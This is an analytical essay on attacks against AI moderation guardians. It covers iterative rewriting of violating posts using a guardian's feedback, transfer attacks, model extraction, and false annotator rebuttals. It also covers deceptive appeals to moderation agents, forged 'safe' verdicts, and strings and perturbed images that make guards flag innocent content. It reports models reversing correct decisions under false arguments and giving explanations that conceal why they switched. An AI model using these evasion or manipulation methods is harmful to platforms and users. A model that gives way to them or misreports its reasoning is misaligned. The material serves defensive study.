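Success rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off. Feedback doesn't account for the whole gap between the columns, because the baseline involves no machine rewriting, and even a first, unguided rewrite may pass more often than the original. The change was very large for some clusters. In one, made up of posts that steered readers to social media accounts, the seven guardians caught every original but let through an average of 94.2% of the final rewrites. Abuse was the hardest category for the attacker, with an average success rate of 62.5%, compared with 91.7% for pornography.

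Jian and colleagues also tested three small open models before and after training them on 5,000 labelled posts from a live moderation platform. Training lowered the attack success rate from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model. For the other two, it rose slightly, from 91.2% to 91.4% and from 90.6% to 92.5%. The training posts were ordinary moderation data, so training on the rewrites themselves might still help.

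### How far to trust the 80%

The benchmark favours the attacker in several ways. The attacking model received about 22 decisions with reasons in each of the twelve rounds, or more than 260 per cluster. A lone seller would see only a fraction of that number, though an organised spam operation might see as many. The test also did not include account bans or any limit on submissions.

The guardians had instructions to pass a post when the evidence was thin. This probably explains some of the originals they missed, but it can't explain the increase, since the instructions stayed the same. The benchmark also contains no permitted posts, so a guardian that blocked everything would get a perfect result.

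The readability rule is weaker than it sounds because the judging model could see the original post, while a reader on the platform would see only the rewrite. For advertising, a rewrite can score 3 even if its contact details take considerable reasoning to recover, and few strangers would make that effort for a supplement advertisement.

People checked the model's judgments on 438 rewrites that had passed a guardian. They found that the violating meaning survived in 228 of the 272 rewrites (84%) the model had counted as readable, and in 128 of the 166 (77%) it had rejected. Jian and colleagues therefore call their success rate a conservative lower bound, but this is doubtful when the rate is so high. If the same proportions apply to the seven leading models, 84% of the reported 80.3% gives about 67% confirmed successes. The other 19.7% of rewrites could add at most 15 points, and only if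 the guardians had passed all of them. The true average would then be between 67% and 82%, which is still a very poor result for the guardians.

Changing the attacking model had a much larger effect. Against the same guardian, Gemini 3.1 Pro, success was 73.0% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 refused, warned about the risks or wrote compliant text in 79.5% of cases, so its low success rate reflects its own safeguards much more than Gemini's strength as a guardian. Each attacking model also judged its own rewrites, so Qwen's lower rate may be partly due to stricter judging. The 80.3% average covers seven guardians facing one cooperative attacker on Chinese posts, and a different attacker or language could change it considerably.

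### Practising on another system

An attack developed against one guardian can also work on another, usually because both miss the same things. This is called transfer. Jian and colleagues took 1,000 final rewrites developed against each of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave them unchanged to the other two models. The success rate fell from 72–77% on the original guardian to 49–55% on the new one. The new guardians would have missed about a third of the original posts anyway, so practice on another model added roughly 14 to 21 percentage points. That is a much smaller gain than direct feedback brought, but it required no queries to the new guardian.

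An attacker can also use the guardian's answers to build a copy to practice on, which researchers call model extraction. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) explains the simplest case, a classifier that computes its score from a weighted sum of *d* inputs. The attacker must find *d* weights and one constant, and each scored answer gives one equation, so *d* + 1 answers are normally enough. For a filter that weighs 10,000 words, that would be 10,001 scored answers. If the guardian returns only its decision, the attacker learns only whether the sum is above or below the threshold, and needs more queries to locate the boundary. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) suggests that returning only labels may be safer, but it also describes ways to extract a model from labels alone.

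For larger models, the attacker can submit many examples and train a substitute on the answers, an approach that *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) studies for image classifiers. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports that outsiders with modest resources can closely approximate a language model's guardrail policies from its answers. The seller only needs a substitute that makes mistakes similar to the guardian's on supplement advertisements, and can then practise on it in private, as with a downloaded guard model.

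### Fewer, vaguer and slower answers

The most obvious defence is to limit retries. In the earlier example, stopping a user after three tries keeps the chance of success at 14%. But someone with ten accounts has thirty tries, which raises it to 79% even if they learn nothing from each attempt. Someone who has practised elsewhere may need only one try. A strict limit also affects honest users trying to fix a post the guardian removed by mistake.

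Kaushik and colleagues suggest that Roblox could reserve a slower, better model for users whose messages the filter has masked more than a set number of times. A small number of users accounted for most of the masked messages. The model could read the surrounding conversation, and games could share masking records. Repeated probing would then bring closer scrutiny, while most users would notice no change.

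Platforms can also reveal less in their answers. Hiding scores from posters is an easy choice, since few honest users need to know that their post scored 0.81. Hiding the decision too, by making a post invisible to others without telling the poster, is more questionable. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) discusses a Facebook study in which removing comments and notifying the people who wrote them made those people less likely to post similar comments. Silent filtering had no significant effect. The study can't separate the effect of the notice from that of the removal, and neither can Grüning and Katsaros's own two Nextdoor trials, which varied what viewers saw rather than how the platform treated posters. But honest posters can't learn the rule if they aren't told about the decision, while a determined attacker can use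 a second account to check whether the post is visible.

Some platforms warn people before they post, which lets an attacker test a message without posting it. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024) raises the concern that users could exploit such warnings to get around moderation, or treat them as a game and take a warning as confirmation that their abuse is hurtful. But Grüning and Katsaros describe a large randomised trial on Twitter in which asking people to reconsider offensive replies reduced both those replies and later offensive tweets. A platform that removed the warnings to hinder attackers would lose that benefit.

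Delaying decisions slows an attacker's learning. If a guardian returns decisions once a day, twelve rounds take twelve days, though an attacker with several accounts can still submit many variants each day. In EvoHarmBench, most of the improvement came in the early rounds, so a short delay wouldn't protect a platform for long. While decisions are pending, either legitimate posts wait or violating posts stay up. Delay doesn't work for live chat, because a reply that appears hours later is useless.

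### Recognising a series of attempts

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed that a guardian keep a history of queries, so it can look for sequences that suggest someone is preparing an attack. Software turns each submission into a list of numbers and measures its distance from earlier ones. Someone testing small changes sends many near-copies, so the software raises an alarm when a group of submissions is unusually close together.

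If the method keeps a separate history for each account, an attacker can spread the series of submissions over several accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) addresses this by searching for similar submissions from all users. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), *Blacklight* reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0% in some tests.

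Attackers who know about the defence do better. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes adaptive attacks that adjust the size and direction of each change so that no two submissions look too similar. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reaches the conclusion in its title, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) still lists known ways around Blacklight. The 2026 paper also warns that harmless but similar images, such as successive stills from a security camera, can trigger false alarms. It discusses flagging accounts that submit many borderline items, but an attacker who has reached the borderline may already be close to success.

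This research deals mostly with images, and text would probably be harder. Thousands of people may post the same slogan or joke on one day, and an honest user correcting a removed post also produces near-copies. But a thorough rewrite may share hardly any words with the previous version. Comparing meanings would catch more rewrites but also group the seller with every member who wrote about recovering from the same illness.

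A guardian can instead rely on information that users can't easily change. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) tested this with 901 candidate models for detecting automated Twitter accounts. The most accurate model was 60.0% susceptible to gaming. Capping susceptibility left 76 candidates, the best of which was 9.9% susceptible. It was slightly worse at telling automated accounts from real ones, with an AUC of 0.727 compared with 0.763 for the most accurate model (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). This approach is harder to apply to text moderation because the poster controls every word, but a guardian could still give some weight to an account's age and history.

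### The poster's claim to a reason

Vague answers hurt people trying to follow the rules. Interviewees in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained that platforms often don't identify the rule behind a removal or ban. One said companies avoid transparency because they fear users will game their systems. Research summarised in *3D4ALL* (2021) found that people who receive an explanation are more likely to consider a removal fair and to behave better afterwards. *RECAST* (2021) cites work in which automated explanations were as effective as those from human moderators.

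However, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found that some accounts posted misleading non-political content more often after being corrected. The study raises the possibility that these users moved to subjects that attract fewer checks.

In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires hosting services to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content as illegal or contrary to their terms. The duty covers demotion as well as removal, which makes it hard to justify hiding content without telling the user. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) makes an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so platforms don't have to explain their decisions to bulk spammers. The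 exception may not cover one seller's invented recovery story.

The law allows some details to be withheld. Logora's *Statement of reasons*, a guide from a company that sells moderation software, lists the decision, the rule, the facts relied on, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. None of these requires disclosing a score, a threshold or the private wording of a prompt. An attacker who is told which public rule was applied also learns little beyond what they could learn by reading the rule.

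Whether to identify the exact sentence is a harder decision, because doing so helps an honest poster and the seller equally. EvoHarmBench can't show how much such reasons help, since the attacking model always received them together with the decisions. A platform can still make reasons harder to collect by explaining removals that count against an account but not unlimited test drafts. The seller then has to accept a recorded violation for every clue, and would need many clues, while most honest users would need only one or two explanations. This works only if replacing a penalised account takes money or effort.

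## Can a guardian be argued into the wrong decision?

A seller who has run out of ways to reword an advertisement can argue for it instead. The argument may appear in the post, for example as a line claiming that a pharmacist approved the text, or in a later appeal. A scoring classifier processes the argument only as more text to score, while a language model can take it into account, which is one reason platforms use language models.

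A guardian needs context to recognise reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse, and it needs to accept corrections because it makes mistakes. But a false explanation comes in the same form as a true one, and the guardian usually can't check the facts or who supplied them.

Language models also tend to agree with people even when those people are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) points out that measuring sycophancy requires knowing whether the person's claim is true, because accepting a correct claim is helpful. *FIGS* (2026), a scoring scheme for longer conversations, counts two faults: reversing a judgment under pressure without new reasons, and failing to change it when genuine new reasons appear.

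Some models change their answers even when the pushback contains no argument. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), pushback with no content changed Llama-3.1-8B's answers on 38.6% of the eligible exam questions, about as often as a stated wrong opinion did (32.8%). The rate was 10.7% for Mistral-7B and 0.8% for Gemma-2-9B. These are small models, and the questions had fixed answers. Many moderation cases have no answer that everyone would accept, so a guardian may have even less basis for keeping its decision.

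Anyone who can post can put a false claim in the content, where the guardian reads it before deciding. A rebuttal attack comes after the decision, so the attacker needs a way to respond to it, such as an appeal form or a reviewer's account.

### The invented annotator

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, tested rebuttals in August 2026. A model first labelled a post as hateful or normal. It then received the post again with its own label and a note saying that a trained human annotator had chosen the opposite label, and it gave a final answer. The annotator was invented, and in the attack tests the note always argued for the wrong label. It took one of four forms:

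- A direct rebuttal gave the annotator's label and no reason.
- A rationale rebuttal added an explanation specific to the post, for example that a hateful remark was a joke within a group.
- A boundary rebuttal said that the annotator had applied a narrower or wider definition of hate speech.
- A combined rebuttal included both the changed definition and the explanation.

GPT-5.1 wrote the explanations, and human reviewers judged more than 97.6% of them relevant and plausible. The posts came from two public datasets: SBIC, which covers stereotypes and social bias, and IHC, which focuses on implied hate. The table gives accuracy on SBIC. The last two columns show accuracy on hateful and normal posts before and after the rebuttal that lowered each model's overall accuracy most.

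| Model | Before | After direct rebuttal | After worst rebuttal | Hateful posts | Normal posts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | 80.5% | 63.4% | 77.7% → 56.1% | 90.1% → 70.6% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 84.8% | 64.7% | 43.7% | 89.3% → 53.8% | 80.2% → 33.6% |
| Claude-4.5 | 85.6% | 41.8% | 37.6% | 82.5% → 34.1% | 88.7% → 41.2% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78.3% | 74.2% | 45.1% | 65.0% → 59.8% | 91.5% → 30.3% |
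| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | 52.2% | 22.3% | 85.2% → 38.1% | 66.6% → 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.0% | 24.2% | 4.2% | 75.1% → 0.8% | 70.9% → 7.5% |

The boundary rebuttal lowered accuracy the most for Gemini-2.5, and the combined rebuttal did so for the other five models. Accuracy before the attack predicted very little about resistance to it. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5 started less than a point apart, but GPT-5.1 lost 24.5% of its initial accuracy and Gemini-2.5 lost 48.5%. These relative losses are close to the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct decisions that the rebuttal reversed.

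The models also differed in how easily a note without reasons misled them. Claude-4.5 lost half its accuracy when the note gave only a label, so a human's reported disagreement was enough to mislead it. GPT-5.1 and Gemma4-E4B lost about four points with the same note and much more when it included reasons. Telling a guardian to require reasons might therefore help a model like Claude-4.5, but it would do little for models that are persuaded by plausible reasons.

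Lu and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were not safer. Before the attack, accuracy on SBIC rose with size, from 64.8% to 74.5% and 78.8%, but after the combined rebuttal it fell with size, from 42.6% to 24.3% and 19.6%. The smallest model called nearly everything hateful after the rebuttal, so it correctly classified 80.1% of hateful posts but only 5.0% of normal ones. Its higher overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that it resisted argument better.

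These results come from a harsh test. Every annotator's note was wrong, so an accuracy of 4.2% means that Llama-3.1-8B almost always followed the note, not that it would be wrong 96% of the time in use. The attacker was also unusually well placed, because someone appealing a removal can't normally present the appeal as a trained annotator's finding. The experiment matches situations where a moderator is dishonest, a reviewer's account has been stolen, or a platform passes outside comments to its guardian as if they came from staff.

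Some of the labels are open to dispute too. In one post labelled hateful in IHC, the writer only hopes that everything goes well at Berkeley that day, and few people could recognise the post as hateful without knowing the occasion. A reversal on such a post is not clear evidence of a bad decision.

### Whitewashing and smearing

Most of the models were easier to persuade that a normal post was hateful than that a hateful post was normal. On IHC, the combined rebuttal cut accuracy across GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B by an average of 69.7% on normal posts and 23.1% on hateful posts.

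In the clearest case, Gemma4-E4B, the combined rebuttal reversed 8% of correct decisions about hateful posts on SBIC and 66% of those about normal posts. Llama-3.1-8B was weaker on hateful posts, where boundary rebuttals reversed more than 99% of its correct decisions on both datasets. Lu and colleagues describe the direction of this weakness as stable for most models, but the combined rebuttal hurt GPT-5.1 more on hateful posts in SBIC and more on normal posts in IHC.

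Part of the tendency towards smearing may come from the original instructions, which defined hateful text as conveying hostility "either explicitly or implicitly". The boundary rebuttal for smearing fits that definition because it told the model to count implied prejudice, while the one for whitewashing contradicts it by telling the model to count only clear and intentional attacks. A model that follows its instructions closely would be more likely to accept the smearing argument. This can't explain Llama-3.1-8B's results, however.

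Lu and colleagues read posts where only one of the two methods had reversed the decision. Explanations tended to work when the post was short or ambiguous, because they supplied a meaning that the text left open. Changed definitions tended to work when the post was clear but the rule was not, for example when a post mentioned a sensitive group without attacking it. An attacker can therefore look for vagueness in either the post or the rule, and operators can only clarify the rule.

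Overall accuracy does not show these directions, which matter a great deal to a community. A guardian with Llama-3.1-8B's weakness would let abusers argue their way out of removals. One with Gemma4-E4B's weakness would mostly keep abuse down, but a hostile reviewer could use it to remove a critic's ordinary posts. Attackers can also make a guardian act against permitted content without using argument.

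### A bad argument stays in the conversation

Some models judged a third time, after a second message. When that message contained a different kind of false argument from the first, accuracy fell further, by 18.3% on average for GPT-5.1 and 30.2% for Qwen3-8B. A model that keeps its decision after one false argument may therefore change it after another.

A mostly neutral request to reconsider didn't restore accuracy either. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by a further 9% to 14%, while Qwen3-8B's changed by only 0.4% to 5.5%, probably because it was already low. The request opened with "Despite that", which a model might take as a sign that its last answer was unsatisfactory. The false argument was also still in the text the model received, so there was no reason to expect a fresh judgment.

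A model's explanations don't reliably reveal whether a rebuttal changed its decision. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to explain its final decisions. After combined rebuttals on SBIC, 60.5% of its explanations acknowledged that the annotator's view had changed its judgment. After boundary rebuttals, as few as 7.9% did, and up to 33.9% of explanations on IHC instead cited evidence in the post for the annotator's label. To a moderator auditing them, those explanations would look like an independent reading of the post.

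*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found a similar problem in models that write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning reduced sycophancy overall but sometimes concealed it. On factual questions, the reasoning often supported one answer and then switched abruptly to the one the user preferred. On questions of opinion, it was more often one-sided, which is much harder to notice. Hate-speech decisions are closer to questions of opinion.

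### Defences that help one side

Lu and colleagues tried three defences that require no retraining, all against the combined rebuttal. One added a second invented annotator, who argued for the correct label in the same format and appeared before the attacker's note. The other two were instructions that followed the revised decision. The "sanity" instruction asked the model to check its label again and ignore any instructions hidden in the note. The "independence" instruction asked it to set the annotator's opinion aside and judge the text alone. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on SBIC:

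| Condition | Overall accuracy | Hateful posts | Normal posts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the attack | 75.9% | 85.2% | 66.6% |
| After the attack | 22.3% | 38.1% | 6.4% |
| With an opposing annotator | 53.7% | 99.8% | 7.6% |
| With the sanity instruction | 28.3% | 35.4% | 21.1% |
| With the independence instruction | 44.3% | 41.6% | 47.0% |

With the opposing annotator, Qwen3-8B labelled 99.8% of the hateful posts and 92.4% of the normal posts as hateful. It had read one argument that each post was hateful and one that it was not, and it nearly always chose the accusation without working out which argument was better. The opposing annotator seems to be the best defence by overall accuracy, but half the posts were hateful, so a program that called everything hateful would score 50%. The 31-point gain came almost entirely from hateful posts, and the attacker's smears of normal posts still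 succeeded.

The same thing happened with Gemma4-E4B, whose accuracy on normal posts fell from 30.4% to 24.2% when Lu and colleagues added the opposing annotator. The added annotator always argued for the label that the dataset counted as correct, an advantage the defence would not have on a live platform. A platform could only argue for the guardian's first decision, which is sometimes wrong.

The independence instruction helped Qwen3-8B mainly on normal posts and barely helped Gemma4-E4B. Neither model returned to its original accuracy. An operator who wants an independent second opinion can get one more directly by rerunning the guardian on the post without the rebuttal. If the model gives stable answers, this would restore the first decision, but it would also discard every honest objection.

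Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, worked far better. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on cases in which a rebuttal followed a first judgment. Accuracy on SBIC after the combined rebuttal rose from 22.3% to 84.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 4.2% to 86.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 32.9% to 85.9% for Gemma3-4B. Accuracy before the rebuttal also rose, to about 87% or 88%, so some of the improvement came from learning the dataset. The remaining losses were mostly on normal posts.

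These results are impressive, but they cover only the kind of false rebuttals the models had trained on. The models could have learned to recognise bad arguments or to ignore annotators. To find out which, researchers would need to test the fine-tuned models with honest corrections, and ideally with arguments written by someone who knows about the fine-tuning.

### What a guardian loses by ignoring objections

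Lu and colleagues tested honest corrections on two models without fine-tuning. They used the same four kinds of note but had the annotator argue for the correct label. With the combined note, accuracy on SBIC rose from 75.9% to 97.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 78.3% to 95.2% for Gemma4-E4B. Averaged over both models, both datasets and all four kinds of note, honest feedback raised accuracy by 14.8 points and false feedback lowered it by 26.5.

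On SBIC, an honest combined note corrected about 78% of Gemma4-E4B's wrong decisions, while a false one reversed about 42% of its correct decisions. The model therefore responded more readily to honest objections, perhaps partly because it was less sure of the decisions it had got wrong.

Suppose a community receives 100 objections to this guardian's decisions. If 35 are honest and 65 are false, the guardian corrects about 27 wrong decisions and reverses about 28 correct ones, so considering objections brings no overall benefit. If 80 are honest, it corrects about 62 wrong decisions and reverses about 8 correct ones. Ignoring every objection would then prevent those 8 errors but leave 80 people with wrong decisions. How readily a guardian should change its decisions depends on the share of objections that are honest. The platform does not know that share, and it can change quickly once attackers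 learn that objections work.

Considering objections can make a guardian more accurate overall and still lead it to the wrong decision in a particular case. If 95% of objections are honest, considering them will improve its accuracy a great deal, but a reviewer who lies about a rival's post still has a good chance of success. If the platform also uses the reversed decisions as training labels, the error can affect later decisions.

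### Deceptive appeals to agents

An agent that can ban an account or issue a refund may have to do more after an appeal than change one word. *PATHWAYS* (Arman, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) presents cases to agents working through a website as a moderator or shop administrator. The information an agent receives at the start often points to the wrong decision, while the decisive evidence is on another page, such as a user's posting history. A revised version of the project, called MIRAGE, adds appeals to a subset of completed Reddit and shopping cases.

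If the agent had decided correctly, it received a plausible but false appeal, for example from a guilty user who claimed that the ban was unlawful. If it had decided wrongly, it received evidence from a third party that supported the correct decision. Arman and colleagues then calculated two rates:

overturned = correct decisions that became incorrect ÷ all initially correct decisions

repaired = incorrect decisions that became correct ÷ all initially incorrect decisions

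False appeals overturned 60.0% of the GPT agent's correct decisions and 52.0% of the Gemini agent's. Honest appeals fully corrected effectively none of the wrong decisions by GPT, Gemini and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent, and 11.1% of those by the 235-billion-parameter Qwen agent. The appeal test had 400 runs across all agents and both kinds of appeal, so each rate rests on few cases. The 11.1%, for example, could be one success in nine attempts.

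Arman and colleagues conclude that the agents are easy to deceive and resist correction. The first claim is well supported, but the second needs qualification. In the smaller Qwen agent's 13 cases with a partial or other outcome, it often accepted the new evidence and admitted its error but didn't lift the ban or issue the refund. Honest appeals may therefore have persuaded the agents more often than the repair rate suggests. Each Qwen agent also had five cases in which it apologised to the deceptive user or began to reverse the decision but did not complete the reversal.

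The measure also makes repairs look rarer than reversals. A repair requires the agent to switch to the one correct action, out of eight on Reddit, whereas a reversal can end in any of the wrong ones. This probably explains much of the contrast with Gemma4-E4B, which had only two words to choose between and repaired most of its wrong labels after an honest note.

The main MIRAGE test suggests why the agents gave in so easily. On Reddit cases that depended on a user's history, agents scored 70.8% for their decisions but only 5.0% for citing the decisive facts. They often reached the right decision without finding the evidence for it, which would leave them with no evidence to rebut a confident false appeal. One practical safeguard would be to let an agent reverse a ban only after it has opened the pages the appeal refers to, though the agent would still have to interpret them correctly.

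### Claims inside the content

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight systems in October 2026. Five were general language models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and two were small classifiers from Meta, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. The eighth was TypeSafe AI's Jev, which writes no text. A developer gives Jev a fixed set of questions, such as whether a message requests something harmful, and it returns a probability for each possible answer.

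The systems were tested on four tasks: screening requests to a chatbot, detecting instructions planted in a tool's output, choosing between the user's task and an attacker's, and detecting phishing emails. Most conditions had 100 cases, and each system received the same attacker-written content. The classifiers were included only where a single label was enough. An attack counted as a success if a system flagged the original case but passed the altered version. Cases that the system had missed from the start did not count.

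In request screening, telling the systems to ignore their question worked on none of them, and simple justifications such as claiming to be a researcher got at most 6% of blocked requests through. That 6% is hard to distinguish from chance, because the language models changed 4.8% to 8.6% of their decisions when given identical input again, while Jev changed 1.0%.

Blocked requests got through much more often when the added text made them look harmless by asking only for a general explanation and giving a teaching purpose. GPT-6 Astra then allowed 56% of the requests it had blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol 54%, and Jev 9%. When Li and colleagues tested the two parts separately, the narrower request produced the entire effect on the language models, and the stated purpose had no effect. Neither part worked alone on Jev.

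Many of these passes may have been correct. A general explanation of why people commit a crime is much less dangerous than instructions for committing it, and the language models may have judged the answer the user wanted, while Jev judged the harmful request the user quoted. Li and colleagues did not record what a chatbot would have replied, so the 56% can't be read as a rate of harmful outcomes. It is even less informative about public posts, because readers see all the abuse in a post, whatever the writer says about its purpose.

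Forged verdicts are more relevant to moderation. The attacker added a field to the input that made it look as if an earlier check had found the content safe. In request screening, none of the eight forgeries got anything past Jev, and the language models let through at most 9%. In phishing detection, Jev let through 19% of the emails it had previously flagged when one forgery was added, 24% with another, and 29% with both.

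| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Three GLM models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests caught | 79% | 79% | 81% | 81–89% |
| False alarms on permitted requests | 27% | 15% | 17% | 9–12% |
| Blocked requests passed after the harmless-looking addition | 9% | 56% | 54% | 15–28% |
| Phishing emails caught | 62% | 64% | 61% | 77–81% |
| False alarms on legitimate emails | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0–1% |
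| Flagged phishing passed after two forged verdicts | 29% | 33% | 28% | 8–11% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of judgment involved. A harmful request usually contains something that matches a listed hazard, and a forged approval does not remove it. In a phishing email, the sender, links, urgency and tone may each look harmless, so the system has to weigh them together, along with any apparent earlier verdict. Fields that merely claimed authority, such as an administrator's approval, got only 3% to 5% of flagged emails past Jev. The explanation is plausible, but only one task of the second kind supports it. Many community rules resemble that task. For instance, a moderator can't apply a rule against advertisements posing as personal stories by looking for one forbidden phrase.

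The largest effect in the study came from adding a sentence that claimed the email was a training example. This made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged. The same attack had no effect on Jev and made the language models miss between 0% and 28% of the phishing they had flagged. Llama Guard 3 was also the weakest phishing detector without an attack. It caught 52% of phishing emails and wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate ones, which is not surprising because it was trained on other categories of harm.

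Prompt Guard 2 reacted in the opposite way to the same sentence. On the task with planted instructions, it flagged 100% of the attacks instead of 66%. Meta trained it to detect text that tries to influence a model, and a remark about how to regard the input looks like such text. Reassurance also backfired with the GLM models. When Li and colleagues added a sentence to permitted requests saying that the wording might sound alarming but was legitimate, these models stopped 19% to 31% of them instead of 9% to 12%.

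Jev resisted manipulation when screening requests, but it also raised the most false alarms. Its 27% false-alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, because the benchmark pairs permitted requests with harmful ones on similar subjects. However, the other systems screened the same permitted requests and blocked fewer of them. A guardian that gives little weight to explanations will be harder to fool, but it will also turn away some people who have good explanations.

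Platforms can at least keep forged verdicts from looking official. Li and colleagues recommend that text an attacker can write never reach Jev as trusted information. The platform would pass on the results of its own checks separately and present any verdict inside a post as part of what the user wrote. The same precaution applies to rebuttals, so a platform should label an appeal as a trained annotator's finding only if it knows that an annotator wrote it.

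A platform can also send uncertain decisions to human reviewers. The harmless-looking addition weakened the decision on 19 of the 79 requests that Jev had originally flagged. Seven of those passed, all with low confidence, so human review of uncertain cases would have caught all seven. This works only if a successful argument leaves the system unsure. In the rebuttal study, Qwen3-8B's average probability for the correct label on normal posts in IHC fell from 0.97 to 0.06 after the combined rebuttal, so it was usually confident in the wrong answer.

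## Can attackers make a guardian punish innocent content?

Someone with access to the review process can get a harmless post flagged by arguing that it is hateful. Attackers can also use mass reports, corrupt the training data or manipulate the input that the guardian judges. The last method requires no accomplices and no influence over training.

### What an attacker gains from a wrongful flag

An attacker's most direct gain is silencing someone. If a guardian removes a critic's posts or suspends their account, the critic loses their audience until someone corrects the mistake. A business might instead want a competitor's service to refuse so many ordinary requests that people stop using it. Security researchers call this denial of service, which attackers usually cause by overloading computers rather than by making a guardian refuse legitimate requests.

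A spammer could also benefit from getting other people's innocent posts flagged, because a longer review queue or a looser filter would help violating posts stay up.

Some attackers use real violations to silence rivals. 404 Media's *Criminals Are Weaponizing Child Abuse Imagery to Ban Discord Servers* describes members of hacking and fraud communities uploading child abuse images to rivals' servers (community spaces on the chat platform Discord) to get them shut down. A guardian that flagged those images would be correct about the content, but blaming the server's owners would be a mistake. An attacker who can cause a false positive gets a similar result without handling illegal images.

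### A short string that blocks other people's requests

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied denial of service against chatbots. In their attack, the victim uses an app that adds a stored template to every request. The attacker gets a short string into the template, for example through malware or by offering the victim a ready-made template. The string is a remnant of harmful text, too garbled for most people to recognise, but it still makes the guardian reject the whole request.

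The attack success rate here is the share of safe requests that the safeguard rejected. When the attacker had the model's weights, a string of about 30 characters, made only of English words, caused Llama Guard 3 to reject 97.4% of safe requests. Averaged over the seven settings tested, the success rate rose with each version of Llama Guard, from 75.5% against the first to 89.5% against the second and 93.2% against the third. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that developers had paid little attention to false positives.

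Attackers who could only query the model were less successful. On Llama Guard 3, they blocked 85.1% of requests with the string at the end and 51.3% with it at a random position. On GPT-4o, they never blocked more than 15.5% of requests, and strings developed on Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7%. The paper attributes GPT-4o's resistance to reasoning, but this explanation is doubtful because GPT-4o is a general model that doesn't normally reason at length before answering. The test also measured whether GPT-4o refused to answer, which is a different task from applying a community's rules to a post.

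Short requests were easier to block than long ones, presumably because the string made up a larger share of the text. This would matter on social media, where most posts are short. But an attacker usually can't insert text into someone else's post, so a moderation platform is less exposed than a chatbot app with shared templates.

Zhang and colleagues tried two existing defences, one of which makes random changes to the input before the guardian judges it. Both made the attack less successful, but they did more damage than many attacks would. On ordinary traffic, the defended guardian caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and wrongly flagged more than 10% of safe ones. At those rates, a platform with 5,000 violating and 995,000 permitted posts a day would catch fewer than 1,500 violations and flag more than 99,500 innocent posts.

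### Pictures that look harmless

Pictures give an attacker a better way to reach other people's posts, because users constantly download and share them. Shi, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, a paper for an August 2026 conference. Their attacker alters harmless pictures, such as landscapes and pets, and publishes them where others will find them. When people use these pictures in their own requests, the guardian rejects the requests.

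A multimodal guard model, which judges pictures and text together, first converts a picture into a list of numbers. Pictures of violence or sexual content tend to produce similar lists. The attack makes many tiny changes to a harmless picture's pixels until its list resembles those of unsafe pictures, while the picture still shows a van or a dog. The attack is white-box, meaning that the attacker needs access to the model's internals, in this case its weights.

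The researchers sampled 100 everyday pictures from each of two public datasets and kept those that Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision had passed. The attack could change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most either 8 or 16 steps. The attacker did not know what a user would write alongside the picture, so the main test paired each picture with ten new requests, such as asking for the background to be removed. The table gives the share that the guard models wrongly flagged, as a range across the two datasets.

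| Guard model | Changes of up to 8 steps | Changes of up to 16 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4–80.5% | 82.8–84.3% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 74.0–77.5% | 78.7–79.2% |
| Qwen-Guard | 78.4–80.6% | 83.2–85.9% |
| ShieldVLM | 70.4–72.8% | 75.6–77.2% |

Before the changes, the models flagged at most 0.4%. That baseline is artificially low because Shi and colleagues replaced any request that triggered a flag with the original picture, but the increase is still very large. Doubling the permitted change added only a few percentage points.

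The attack also worked on pictures without any text, with success rates of 75% and 78% on Llama Guard 3 Vision. An attacker could also choose which violation the model reported. When the attack targeted violent crime, the same model gave that label to 80.6% of the altered pictures, and when it targeted sex-related crime, the figure was 79.8%. On a platform where some categories bring an immediate ban, this would let an attacker choose a severe penalty.

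Shi and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible, but they support this with example pictures and a computed distortion score rather than a test with viewers. The score was 0.21 for the smaller changes and 0.31 for the larger ones, where 0 means no difference. People scrolling past a picture on a phone would probably miss the changes, but these scores don't show that a careful viewer would.

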